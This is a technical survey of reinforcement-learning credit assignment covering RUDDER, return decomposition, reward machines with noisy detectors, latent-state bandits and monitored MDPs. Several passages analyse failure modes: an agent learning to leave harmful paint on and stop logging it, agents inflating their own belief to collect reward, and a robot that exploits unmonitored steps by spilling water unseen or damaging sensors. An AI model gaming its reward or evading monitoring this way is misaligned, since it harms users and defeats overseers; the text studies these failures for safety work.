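The agent learns faster when the network predicts well. If the predictions are perfect, the new rewards still to come after any action average zero, as the two delays do in the example. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone, without passing values back through time. These ideal rewards are generally non-Markovian, since each depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. This isn't a problem here because the learner no longer relies on the Bellman equation.

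In one of the paper's tests, an agent on a grid could walk to a bomb and try to defuse it for a large but uncertain reward at the end, or walk away and collect small immediate rewards. RUDDER learned the task faster than Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods at every delay tested, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The results were less decisive on 52 Atari video games, where adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, raised the final score on 29 games and lowered it on 23. The gains were clearest on four games that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards.

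On the 50-step watch task, Selvakumar found that RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, while a simpler method needed 1,532. The simpler method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state respond to the agent's actions, then averages the whole return for each brand and action, ignoring the record of transport trouble. This amounts to Monte Carlo learning with a well-chosen table, and it leaves all the transport noise in the averages. In a task with one important decision and a small, fully visible state, finding that decision helped more than removing the noise. Selvakumar also adapted the idea to a language-model agent, whose success rate rose from 35% to 46%, but each method was trained only once.

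### Other ways to divide the return

The simplest alternative is uniform redistribution, which needs no network. It divides each episode's return equally among its steps, then averages each state-action pair's shares over all the episodes in which the pair occurred. But a harmless step that often occurs in good episodes gets as much credit as the step that made them good.

Another approach fits a reward for each state and action so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. The usual loss is the squared difference between that sum and the return. With a thousand steps and only one return per episode, many sets of rewards may fit equally well, and some give the agent little guidance. Computing the loss also requires predicting the reward at every step of a long episode.

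Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduce the computation by sampling K of the T steps and multiplying their total by T/K. They prove that the average loss equals the full squared error plus a penalty:

T² · (variance of the rewards within the episode) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

For example, suppose the fitted rewards for four steps are 10.5, −7, 0 and 0, which correctly add up to 3.5. Sampling one step at a time (K = 1) gives estimates of the total of 42, −28, 0 and 0. Their average is right, but each has a large error, so training pulls all four rewards towards an equal share of 0.875, and the method reduces to uniform redistribution. The penalty disappears when all steps are sampled (K = T). K therefore determines how much evidence it takes to move credit away from an equal split.

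In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut each episode in two at a random point. They train a recurrent network to score the two parts so that the scores add up to the return. The reward for a step is the episode's score through that step minus its score through the previous step. A second network averages these differences into a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The sum of these averaged rewards matches the return on average across episodes, but not necessarily in each one.

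The experiments used seven simulated robot tasks that gave reward only at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The method beat RUDDER on all seven and learned faster than both uniform redistribution and Ren and colleagues' method on most. One or five cuts worked best. Training with no cuts did not push the network to divide the return sensibly. With a cut at every step, the network could not represent patterns that span several steps.

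### Adding a language model's knowledge of the task

These methods all start without any information about what matters in a task. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gets that information from a language model. Given a description of the task and the state, GPT-4o writes code that computes a few scores for each step. For a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, the scores include height, stability and safe control. A small network then learns to turn the scores into rewards for each step that add up to the return.

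For the humanoid, this replaces 376 state variables with about six scores. The average correlation with the true step reward rises from 0.20 for the state variables to 0.49 for the scores. In a predator-prey game, the scores' correlation is only 0.12. The method, called LaRe, beat earlier decomposition methods on four robot tasks and six multi-agent tasks. On some tasks it also outperformed agents that received the true reward at every step, which Qu and colleagues attribute to useful factors, such as stability, that the true reward leaves out. Without a check that sent error messages back to the language model, its code ran in at most 40% of cases.

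Several successors change what receives the credit or how the method estimates it:

- *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) models each step's reward as a probability distribution. The usual squared-error loss is the special case in which the uncertainty is fixed. The paper reports faster learning and better final policies on simulated robots.
- *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to the events that best explain an outcome, however long ago they happened, and keeps the total unchanged.
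- *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) extends LaRe by scoring each step against the current subgoal instead of the whole task.

Much of the recent work concerns language models, which often write thousands of words of reasoning before a checker grades the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core credit assignment methods for these models. GRPO, the most common training algorithm, gives every part of the reasoning the same credit.

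*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's idea without a separate prediction network. It splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, measures the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer and a reference solution. Segments that raise these probabilities earn more credit. Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five mathematics tests. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 85.0% with GRPO and to 90.8% with RREDCoT. On the 2025 AIME, GRPO scored higher, 60.0% to 58.3%. Each AIME result covers 240 attempts, so the differences are 14 and 4 attempts. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power, and the comparison doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same amount.

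### Recovering a hidden state from whole-episode scores

Most of these methods assume that the return is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. This assumption fails when someone scores a whole episode and their view of a late step depends on what they saw earlier. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case. In multiple instance learning, only groups of items have labels. Here, each episode is a group and its steps are the items.

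They built four navigation tasks in which the state records only the agent's position. The agent earns reward in a treasure zone, but the amount depends on something else:

- In Timer, each step in the zone costs 1 during the first half of the episode and earns 1 after that.
- In Moving, the zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the zone pays only if the agent has already collected a key.
- In Charger, the zone pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging area.

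For each task, the researchers trained models on 5,000 episodes, each labelled only with its return. They compared a network without memory with three LSTM models. The first LSTM predicts the return and takes differences between successive predictions, like RUDDER, but its training loss uses only the final prediction. The second predicts a reward at each step and adds them up. The third does the same but also receives the current state and action directly, so its memory only has to hold the relevant history.

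The third model was the most accurate on average. In Charger, its mean squared error for the return was 0.125, compared with 7.78 for the network without memory. The results for Timer show that accurate return predictions don't guarantee accurate predictions of the reward at each step. The first LSTM predicted returns better than the second, with an error of 3.2 against 7.3. But its error for step rewards was about 102, compared with 0.26 for the second, in a task where the true rewards are only −1, 0 and 1. Early and colleagues think this is probably because the first model never computes step rewards during training. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), a study of a card game, also separates the test of whether a model predicts the outcome from the test of whether its predictions help the learner.

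Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the LSTM's hidden state as an extra observation, which makes the reward Markov again. Agents using the third model came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and the true hidden state, and did better than them on Timer. Agents given the true reward without the hidden state did very poorly. With fewer than 30% of its labels shuffled, the third model was still more accurate on nearly every measure than the memoryless network trained on clean labels. However, all the labels came from a program, and human scores may contain systematic errors that shuffling doesn't imitate.

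The method also assumes that the hidden state follows from past states and actions and that it never affects the environment. A rater's mood could fit these assumptions, but a hidden fault that changes how a machine behaves would not.

### When a harmless step takes the blame

Suppose some old watches have radium paint on their dials. The agent can strip the paint, for a return of 0, or leave it on. Leaving it on adds 1 to the return but harms the buyer, which subtracts 10 at the end, so the return is −9. Whenever the agent leaves the paint on, it next writes "paint left on" in the log.

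In the training data, every harmful episode contains both the decision and the log entry, so a network may lower its prediction only when it reaches the entry. The new rewards are then +1 for leaving the paint and −10 for recording it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a closely related failure the explaining-away problem, in which later states already contain the information, so the action that caused the outcome gets no credit. They reduce it by giving the network the changes between successive states. They also warn that redistribution can produce spurious rewards.

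With the correction at the end, leaving the paint still has a total return of −9, with or without the log entry. An agent that adds up all later rewards will eventually learn to strip the paint. But RUDDER is fastest when the agent learns only from immediate rewards, which make leaving the paint look better than stripping it. That agent learns to leave the paint on and stop recording it. The −10 then arrives as a correction at the end, and the agent doesn't connect it to any action. Retraining the network on the new episodes may fix the mistake, but more buyers come to harm in the meantime. RUDDER's "safe exploration" phase is meant to keep the agent from getting stuck and sets no limit on harm.

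The danger is greater when a learned reward replaces the original and nothing corrects it. The data establish only the two steps' total, −9, so rewards of +1 and −10 fit as well as −9 and 0. Under the first pair, leaving the paint and skipping the log has a predicted return of +1, which beats stripping the paint. This error is exploitable because the harmful policy is now the best one under the learned reward. Ren and colleagues' penalty would favour −4.5 for each step, which makes stripping the paint the best choice again, but an agent that leaves the paint still gains by skipping the log. In LaRe, if the generated code scores record-keeping but ignores the paint, the network can't assign the blame correctly. If the designer freezes the reward model before training the agent, as Early and colleagues did, new episodes can't correct it.

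More episodes of the same kind don't help, because the two steps always occur together. The designer can separate them without harming anyone by having the agent strip the paint and write "paint left on" anyway. The return stays at 0, which shows that the log entry isn't the cause. Leaving the paint on without recording it would be equally informative, but would harm another buyer. To choose the safe experiment, the designer must already know which step is harmless. A safety label that covers a whole stretch of behaviour creates the same ambiguity about which step was responsible.

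## A robot that must infer the state its reward depends on

A warehouse robot lifts parcels with either a suction cup or a claw, and each successful lift earns a reward of 1. The claw works half the time. The cup works 80% of the time in dry air but only 20% in damp air, and the robot has no humidity sensor. The air stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. The coffee robot could have found the missing fact about its own past in a full log of events, but no log contains the humidity, so this robot can only infer it from whether its lifts succeed.

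Let b be the robot's belief that the air is dry. After a successful lift with the cup, Bayes' rule gives

new b = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

Starting from even odds, one success raises the belief to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The air may change before the next round, so the belief for that round is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A second success would raise it to 0.92 for that round and 0.84 for the one after. A failure would instead lower it to 0.42 for that round and 0.43 for the one after.

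The cup works with probability 0.2 + 0.6b, so it is the better choice whenever b is above 0.5. A robot that knew the humidity would average 0.65 per round. A learner without memory finds that both grippers work half the time, and averages 0.5.

A robot can track the belief and still not close this gap. Suppose it always picks the gripper with the better odds, and its first lift with the cup fails. Its belief for the next round is 0.26, so it switches to the claw. The claw works equally well in dry and damp air, so the robot learns nothing about the air from using it. The belief rises to 0.31, then 0.35, and approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so the robot never uses the cup again. Its average reward is 0.5. A robot that retries the cup after two rounds with the claw gives up a little reward to find out whether the air has changed. The first such retry has only a 41% chance of working, but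 this robot's average reward is 0.54.

### Using the last reward as a clue

Jin, Hung and colleagues (2026) study such problems in *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits*. In a bandit problem, each action, called an arm, earns a reward but doesn't affect later rounds. In their version, each arm's average reward depends on a hidden state that changes by itself. Their example is an advertising platform that can't see whether a user is browsing or ready to buy.

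UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps an average reward for each arm, adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. Each average combines rewards from all the hidden states. LC-UCB, the simplest of the new methods, predicts each arm's next reward from the last arm played and the reward it gave, without computing a belief about the hidden state or estimating how the state changes. It relies on the last reward being a clue to the last state, and on the state changing slowly enough for that clue to still apply.

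A single reward may not reveal the state. Suppose arm 0 gives a reward of 0.4 in two different states, while arm 1 gives 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Playing only arm 0 doesn't show which state holds, and therefore which arm is better. Playing both arms in quick succession does, because the rewards are (0.4, 0.3) in the first state and (0.4, 0.5) in the second. The adaptive method AdaSP-UCB plays both arms this way when its last prediction was badly wrong, when the two arms look almost equally good, or when the last pair is about seven rounds old.

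The table shows regret, the total shortfall against an agent that knows the hidden state, over 20,000 rounds with two arms. The standard setting has ten states, a 99% chance of staying in the same state, and reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each of the other rows changes one of these values. The sliding-window method averages only recent rewards.

| Setting | Last action and reward (LC-UCB) | Adaptive probing (AdaSP-UCB) | Sliding window | UCB1 |
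|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,530 | 708 | 1,477 | 2,763 |
| 2 states | 118 | 586 | 1,394 | 1,102 |
| 50 states | 2,067 | 709 | 1,501 | 3,504 |
| 50% chance of staying | 3,625 | 4,517 | 4,953 | 4,378 |
| Noise of 0.5 | 2,481 | 4,118 | 2,041 | 3,120 |

With two states, using the last action and reward cuts UCB1's regret by almost 90%. With more states, a single reward is not enough to tell many of them apart, so LC-UCB does slightly worse than the sliding window with ten states and much worse with 50. Probing helps when there are more states, but it fails when the state often changes between the two halves of a probe or when noise hides the difference between the pairs. A platform that can show different ads to two users at once avoids the first problem, and this version of probing had a regret of only 452 in the standard setting.

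Jin and colleagues also derive a bound for how often to probe when there are two states. If a probe carries the same penalty as one wrong choice and the state changes with probability q per round, the bound is lowest when probes are about √(2/q) rounds apart, which is 14 rounds for q = 0.01 and four or five for q = 0.1.

All these experiments were simulations, and the agent's actions never affected the hidden state. The setting therefore excludes a robot whose actions wear out its own gripper.

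### When the event detector makes mistakes

A reward machine gives a robot the memory it needs if the robot detects the relevant events correctly. Suppose the coffee robot's bell detector gives a false alarm in 1% of steps. The chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Each false alarm moves the machine to "open request" and sends the robot on a wasted trip, after which the machine returns to its first state. Many tasks have no such reset. If the task is to collect gold and then go to a depot, one false detection of gold makes the tracked state wrong for the rest of the episode.

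Detections of rare events are especially unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Two of the 108 cells in an office grid have a coffee machine, and a detector is right 99% of the time whether or not one is there. If the robot visited every cell once, the detector would produce an average of 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones. A single detection therefore has only a 65% chance of being correct.

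In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this problem for an agent that has a reward machine and an unreliable detector. The agent receives the correct reward during training but not afterwards. They prove that the problem is a POMDP whose hidden state pairs the environment's state with the machine's, as in the product construction for the coffee task. Because the detector's output is already implied by the agent's history, a good detector makes the best possible behaviour easier to learn but doesn't change what that behaviour is.

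They compare three ways to track the machine's state. The first, Naive, treats the detector's best guess as fact. If M(h) is the set of events the detector reports for history h, and δᵤ is the machine's transition function, the tracked state û changes by

û(t) = δᵤ(û(t − 1), M(h))

This rule keeps no record of doubt, and it carries every mistake forward.

The second, Independent Belief Updating (IBU), stores a probability for every machine state. The detector now gives a probability M(h)[σ] for each possible set of events σ, and the update is

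b(t)[u] = sum of b(t − 1)[u′] × M(h)[σ], over all u′ and σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u

In the gold task, if a dig has a 30% chance of having found gold, IBU moves 30% of the probability from "no gold yet" to "has gold".

The third, Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM), trains a model, such as a recurrent network, to predict the machine state from the whole history, rather than combining separate detections by a fixed rule. The training uses episodes labelled with the true machine state.

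IBU treats the detector's errors at different steps as independent, so it can overestimate the chance of success, even though it seems a natural fix for Naive. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly in a cell that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold. IBU calculates the chance of having found gold after k digs as 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct figure stays at 30%, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, however many times the robot digs there.

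Li and colleagues also prove that IBU sometimes can't correct its errors. Suppose a fair coin flip before the episode, hidden from the robot, determines whether an event occurs at every step or never. The event moves the machine permanently to a new state. After one uninformative observation, the correct probability that the machine is in the new state is 50%. The next observation reveals that the event never occurs, so the correct probability falls to zero. IBU's estimate can't fall below 50%, because no transition leads out of the new state.

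### Four tests of belief tracking

The researchers tested these methods on four tasks. In Gold Mining, a small grid contains four cells of gold and two of worthless pyrite. In Traffic Light, a car fetches a package and drives home, with a penalty on arrival if it ran a red light. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one in three chance of already being done, but the robot can't tell until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches an instruction and then enter a portal.

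| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Stays outside | Goes in and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

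In all four tasks, TDM learned about as fast as an agent with perfect event detection and reached a similar final reward. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any task. In the three larger tasks, this agent was Recurrent PPO, which adds a recurrent network to PPO. These results are averages over eight runs. On recorded episodes from a random policy, TDM also predicted the machine state more accurately than the other two methods in every task, including Colour Matching, where the other agents did adequately because they could resolve their uncertainty by driving right up to a pillar.

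The reversing car is the clearest safety failure. The light is usually red less than half the time, so the detector's best guess is that no violation occurred. If the light were red on 40% of crossings, ten crossings in reverse would include four violations on average, but the tracked state would record none of them because naive tracking cannot represent a 40% chance. More data would not have fixed this, since the researchers kept training the Traffic Light and Kitchen detectors on the agent's own experience.

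IBU fails for a different reason. The agent could learn to manipulate its own belief even though the reward in training was correct. While the robot waits outside the kitchen, the tracked probability that a given chore is done rises as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ and passes 98% after ten steps, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. In Gold Mining, each extra dig in the same cell moves the agent to a belief with a higher estimated value, and Q-learning credits the dig with that increase.

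### Learning the memory as well

Li and colleagues start with a reward machine that someone has already written. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) learn one from experience and use it as memory in a partly hidden environment. In their example, pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in, and it earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie.

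A machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie predicts every reward, but it doesn't help the agent find the next cookie. Reward conflicts, which Hyde and Santos used to detect missing memory, wouldn't reveal this problem, because what the agent sees and does already determines the reward. The agent still needs to know where the cookie is. A three-state machine would be enough for it to behave optimally, by pressing the button, looking in the blue room, and going to the green room if the cookie isn't there. But to recognise such a machine, the learner would have to work out the best policy for every candidate machine.

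Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore search for the machine that best predicts the next observation. Here it has four states: no cookie, a cookie that could be in either room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. Their agents learned the machine and the policy together, and on three tasks with partly hidden states they significantly outperformed three standard methods that used recurrent networks as memory (A3C, PPO and ACER). The designer still has to supply detectors for events such as "pressed the button", and the method assumes these detectors work.

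Parac and colleagues drop that assumption. Their method, Prob-IRM, alternates between learning a machine and learning a policy. It uses the detector's probabilities to draw ten possible event sequences at random from each recorded episode. A logic-based program then searches for a small machine that explains most of these sequences, with a penalty for each one it doesn't explain. Unlike Hyde and Santos's solver, Prob-IRM can therefore leave a sensor error unexplained. It searches for a new machine when its belief at the end of episodes differs too much from the actual outcome. The method assumes that it always receives the correct outcome.

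The main tests varied the confidence of only one detector, the one for the first required event, setting it to 100% (no noise), 90% or 80%. In the task with no fixed first event, they varied two detectors. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a handwritten machine on most of the six tasks, three set in an office and three with moving coloured balls. An older method that treats every detection as correct solved the office tasks with perfect detectors but did much worse with noisy ones. Recurrent PPO failed all three office tasks, even without noise.

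With all detectors at 80%, agents reliably learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five. If the detectors have an 80% chance of recording each event correctly, they record a sequence of three without error 51% of the time and a sequence of five 33% of the time, and false alarms lower both figures.

When every detector in the coffee task was noisy, the machine learned by Prob-IRM worked better than the handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, the estimated probability that the coffee had been fetched and delivered grew a little at every step, which could end an episode too early. It grew more slowly with the learned machine. The correct description of a task is therefore not always the best one to use with an unreliable detector.

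### Memory trained for reward instead of prediction

If nobody can name the relevant events, there is nothing to build a reward machine from. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) handle this case in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has a fixed number of internal states with no preset meaning. One network, ν, chooses the next internal state from the previous one, the last action and the new observation. Another, φ, chooses the action from the internal state. The direction for improving both is the average, over episodes, of

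sum over t of (reward from step t onward) × gradient of [ log ν(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) + log φ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Training treats a change of memory like an action, making it more likely if a high return tends to follow. In *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026), the agent also learns the rule for updating its memory.

Most earlier methods train the memory to predict future observations, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do. Kar and colleagues compared their method with two of these, AIS-KL and AIS-MMD, on five tasks, including repairing a machine with hidden wear and treating patients with hidden toxicity and drug resistance. Each method had a million steps and ten runs per task, and their method had the highest median score in all five.

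That median uses each run's best result out of about a hundred evaluations, which favours a method whose performance fluctuates, as this one's did in the navigation tasks. However, the method was also ahead on the average learning curves. The researchers didn't compare it with a standard recurrent network trained on reward. Their proof guarantees convergence to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy.

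Reward can also be a weak training signal for memory. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) proposes a test in which the agent chooses some symbols in a sequence and chance chooses the rest. In one version, the agent receives a reward of 1 only if the final number of 1s is even. An agent that forgets just one of the symbols chosen by chance knows no more about whether the count is even than one that forgets them all, so remembering only some of them does not increase its expected reward.

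A memory trained only for reward may also discard information that affects safety but not reward. Suppose a robot's hidden wear doesn't affect its output until a part breaks and injures someone, and the injury counts only as a separate safety cost. A memory trained on reward alone could omit the wear level. Training it on prediction might preserve that information if wear also changes what the robot observes.

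### Errors that repeat

A correct belief prevents the false certainty that sent the car through red lights, and it accounts for repeated evidence. In the office grid, a second alarm in the same cell raises the probability of coffee from 65% to 99.5%, if the detector's errors on the two readings are independent.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something in a cell, such as a reflection, sets off the detector every time. If the robot accounts for this, the probability it assigns to coffee never rises above 95%, however often it looks. The 99.5% came from treating two detections as independent evidence, when the same fault could have caused both.

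Errors that fade with time are less serious, but they still make averaging less effective. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each further step, the average of 100 readings is about as precise as the average of six independent ones. The robot can wait longer between readings, or infer the detector's condition as another hidden state. Neither remedy works against a permanent fault unless the robot has another source of evidence, such as a second sensor or the true reward.

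TDM can learn such patterns only if they occur in its labelled episodes. Li and colleagues warn that some machine transitions may be too rare to learn. In a safety task, these could be the accidents. A false belief can also undermine protections that rely on it, such as shields that block an action if it is unsafe in any state the robot still considers possible.

Prob-IRM updates its belief by the same rule as IBU, so it has the same weakness. In one test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated detectors with trained classifiers, and both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine ended with suboptimal policies. Part of the reason may be that a fixed classifier repeats its mistakes, because it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input.

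Prob-IRM also computes the training reward from the belief. Apart from extra rewards for partial progress, the reward at each step is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final belief, so the agent is rewarded for appearing to succeed. Suppose the detector for the last event misfires whenever the robot stands in a certain corner, and each alarm there implies a 65% chance that the task is complete. The robot can then get a reward of 0.65 by walking to the corner. The true outcome would contradict the belief and might trigger a search for a new machine, but it would use the same detector.

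## An agent whose supervisor is sometimes absent: rewards that exist but are not shown

A household robot learns its chores from its owner's feedback. If it spills water while the owner is at home, it receives a negative reward. If the owner is out, the spill is just as bad, but the robot receives no reward signal. Unlike the warehouse robot, which couldn't observe the humidity but always observed whether a lift had worked, the household robot can observe its whole situation but sometimes can't observe how well it did.

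Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, use this robot to introduce a model of such problems. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, has two parts:

- The environment has a state sᵉ, an action aᵉ and a reward rᵉ, as in an ordinary decision process.
- The monitor determines whether the agent sees rᵉ. Its state sᵐ might record whether a sensor is on, its action aᵐ might be a request for feedback, and its reward rᵐ is often a charge for monitoring.

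At each step the agent sees both states, chooses both actions and receives rᵐ. For rᵉ, it receives either the true value or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". The general definition also allows a monitor that alters the reward, but the results below assume a truthful one. The agent's behaviour can affect the monitor, for instance when the robot walks out of a sensor's range, but the monitor never affects rᵉ. The agent must maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ it never saw, so a spill counts just as much when the house is empty.

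In a POMDP, the agent has to infer the state. In a Mon-MDP, it knows the state and can explore the whole environment, but it can't always judge its actions because some rewards are hidden. A problem can have both difficulties. Mon-MDPs also differ from problems with sparse rewards, where the agent sees a reward at every step and a 0 means the step earned nothing. In a Mon-MDP, a hidden reward appears as ⊥ and could have any value.

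### What happens when a missing reward counts as zero

An agent that records an unseen reward (⊥) as 0 can end up choosing the worse of two routes. Parisi and colleagues show this with three locations, A, B and C. A round trip from B to A earns −10 and +2, a total of −8, and a round trip from B to C earns −1 and +1, a total of 0, so the agent should shuttle between B and C. It sees the reward for a move only if it asks, and asking carries no penalty. But an agent that records ⊥ as 0 can ask only on the moves with positive rewards. It then records +2 for each round trip to A and +1 for each round trip to C, so it shuttles between A and B.

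Treating unseen rewards as zero changes the task, because the agent can then avoid any penalty by going unmonitored. The household robot could learn to spill water where its owner won't notice, or to damage the sensors.

The researchers compared five treatments of missing rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, −10 in penalty cells and −0.2 for each monitored step. In one version the agent requests monitoring step by step, and in another it switches monitoring on and off with a button. Under the best policy, the agent avoids the penalty cells and doesn't use monitoring it no longer needs. Each treatment led to the same policy in all 100 runs.

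| Treatment of a missing reward | Monitoring on request | Monitoring by button |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored and asks only at the goal | Presses the button and doesn't avoid penalty cells |
| Skip the update | Asks at every step | Moves at random when monitoring is off |
| Learn separate values for rᵉ and rᵐ, then maximise their sum | Optimal | Walks into a wall in one corner |
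| Learn separate values, but choose the environment action first | Optimal | Leaves monitoring on |
| Fill in the average of past observed rewards | Optimal | Optimal |

The last method keeps a table R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) of the average reward observed for each environment state and action. It runs Q-learning on the joint states and actions, with R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ as the reward. Since R̂ ignores the monitor's state, a reward of −10 that the agent sees once with monitoring on also counts toward the estimate it uses for that environment state and action when monitoring is off.

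Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can get from any joint state to any other, every environment reward is visible under some monitor state and action, and the monitor is truthful. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is hard to ensure when the agent must pay to see rewards.

### Paying to look

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, put an agent near the left end of a corridor with a small coin in the leftmost cell and a large coin in the rightmost. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it has pressed a button that turns monitoring on, and each step with monitoring on subtracts 1 from its total reward. The agent receives a coin's reward even when it can't see it. The best policy therefore goes straight to the large coin with monitoring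 off, but the agent has to turn monitoring on to learn this.

Many exploration methods, like R-max, assume that anything untried gives a high reward. Suppose the left coin is worth 0.1 and is one move away, the right coin is worth 1 and is six moves away, and γ is 0.99. If the agent starts by valuing both coins at 1, the left coin looks worth 0.99 after discounting and the right coin 0.94. The agent goes left and receives ⊥, which doesn't correct its estimate, so it goes left again in every later episode and earns a discounted reward of 0.10 each time.

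If the agent visited the small coin once while monitored, it would change its behaviour and gain about 0.84 in every later episode. It never makes that visit, because it rates every plan that includes pressing the button below the same plan without it. A reward model doesn't help, since the agent never collects the data to correct it. Posterior sampling, which draws a plausible world at random and acts optimally for it, also fails because pressing the button isn't optimal in any of the plausible worlds. Adding visible penalties that shrink as the agent nears the large coin wouldn't help either, because the small coin would still look as valuable and taking it would end the penalties sooner.

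The researchers have the agent explore without reference to reward. At each step t, the agent finds the combination of joint state and action that it has tried least often, and divides log t by N, the number of times it has tried it. If (log t)/N is above a threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best estimated value. With the researchers' threshold of 0.01, an agent at step 10,000 explores if it has tried any combination fewer than about 921 times.

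To learn how to reach each combination, the agent learns a "successor function" for it, the expected discounted number of future visits to that combination. Q-learning can estimate this function using an artificial reward of 1 whenever the combination occurs. The agent sees this reward whatever the monitor does. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent tries every combination infinitely often while the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero.

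The experiments used eight small environments, with rewards either fully visible or controlled by one of five kinds of monitor. One monitor hides non-zero rewards at random half the time. With the others, the agent must make a request that carries a penalty, use a button, choose the right one of four experts, or complete a correct sequence of penalized actions to see rewards. Over 100 runs per setting, the new method was the only one of six to reach the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors. In River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the large reward, its lead over the other methods was not significant. Pure optimism was the best method in deterministic environments with visible rewards, but it failed even when rewards were only hidden at random.

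The even coverage that makes this work is also a hazard. In one environment, toxic clouds carry a penalty of 10, and the exploration rule leads the agent into them as readily as anywhere else. The ratio never fell to the threshold within the training budgets used, so the agent was still exploring when training ended.

### Outcomes that nobody can ever observe

All of this assumes that the agent can see every reward under some condition. If one reward is never shown, many environments look identical to the agent, and there may be no policy that is optimal in all of them. Parisi and colleagues call a problem unsolvable when no such policy exists, and hopeless when the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards.

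Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with three actions. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which. Suppose the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1, and call the unseen reward x. An agent that goes left with probability p and up otherwise earns an average of

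p · x + (1 − p) · 0.1

In the worst case x is −10, and the average return is 0.1 − 10.1p. This is highest at p = 0, so an agent that maximises its worst-case return makes the minimax choice and never goes left, even if the treasure was there all along.

The argument extends to longer tasks. A policy's return weights each reward by how often the policy is expected to earn it. These weights are never negative, so lowering a hidden reward can't raise any policy's return. Every policy's return is therefore lowest when all the never-observable rewards take their minimum value, r_min. To plan for this worst case, the designer can set each of these rewards to r_min and solve an ordinary decision problem. The agent then avoids hidden outcomes whenever it has a better alternative, but it may still cross a hidden cell if that is the only way to a large enough reward.

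Whether minimax is too cautious here depends on the stakes. An agent that assigned probability q to the treasure would go left only if 11q − 10 > 0.1, which requires q to be above about 92%. Caution is therefore right unless the agent is nearly certain. If the snake were worth only −1, the threshold would drop to 55%, but minimax would still rule out going left. The agent can't gather data to estimate q, because going left never reveals the reward.

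### Telling "rarely visible" from "never visible"

A purely pessimistic agent also avoids rewards it merely hasn't seen yet. Kazemipour and colleagues address this problem with Monitored MBIE-EB, an algorithm that alternates between two kinds of episode.

In an "optimize" episode, the agent plans with its estimates of the transitions and of both rewards, plus bonuses that shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations. If it has never seen a particular environment reward, it assumes that reward is r_min instead of making an optimistic guess.

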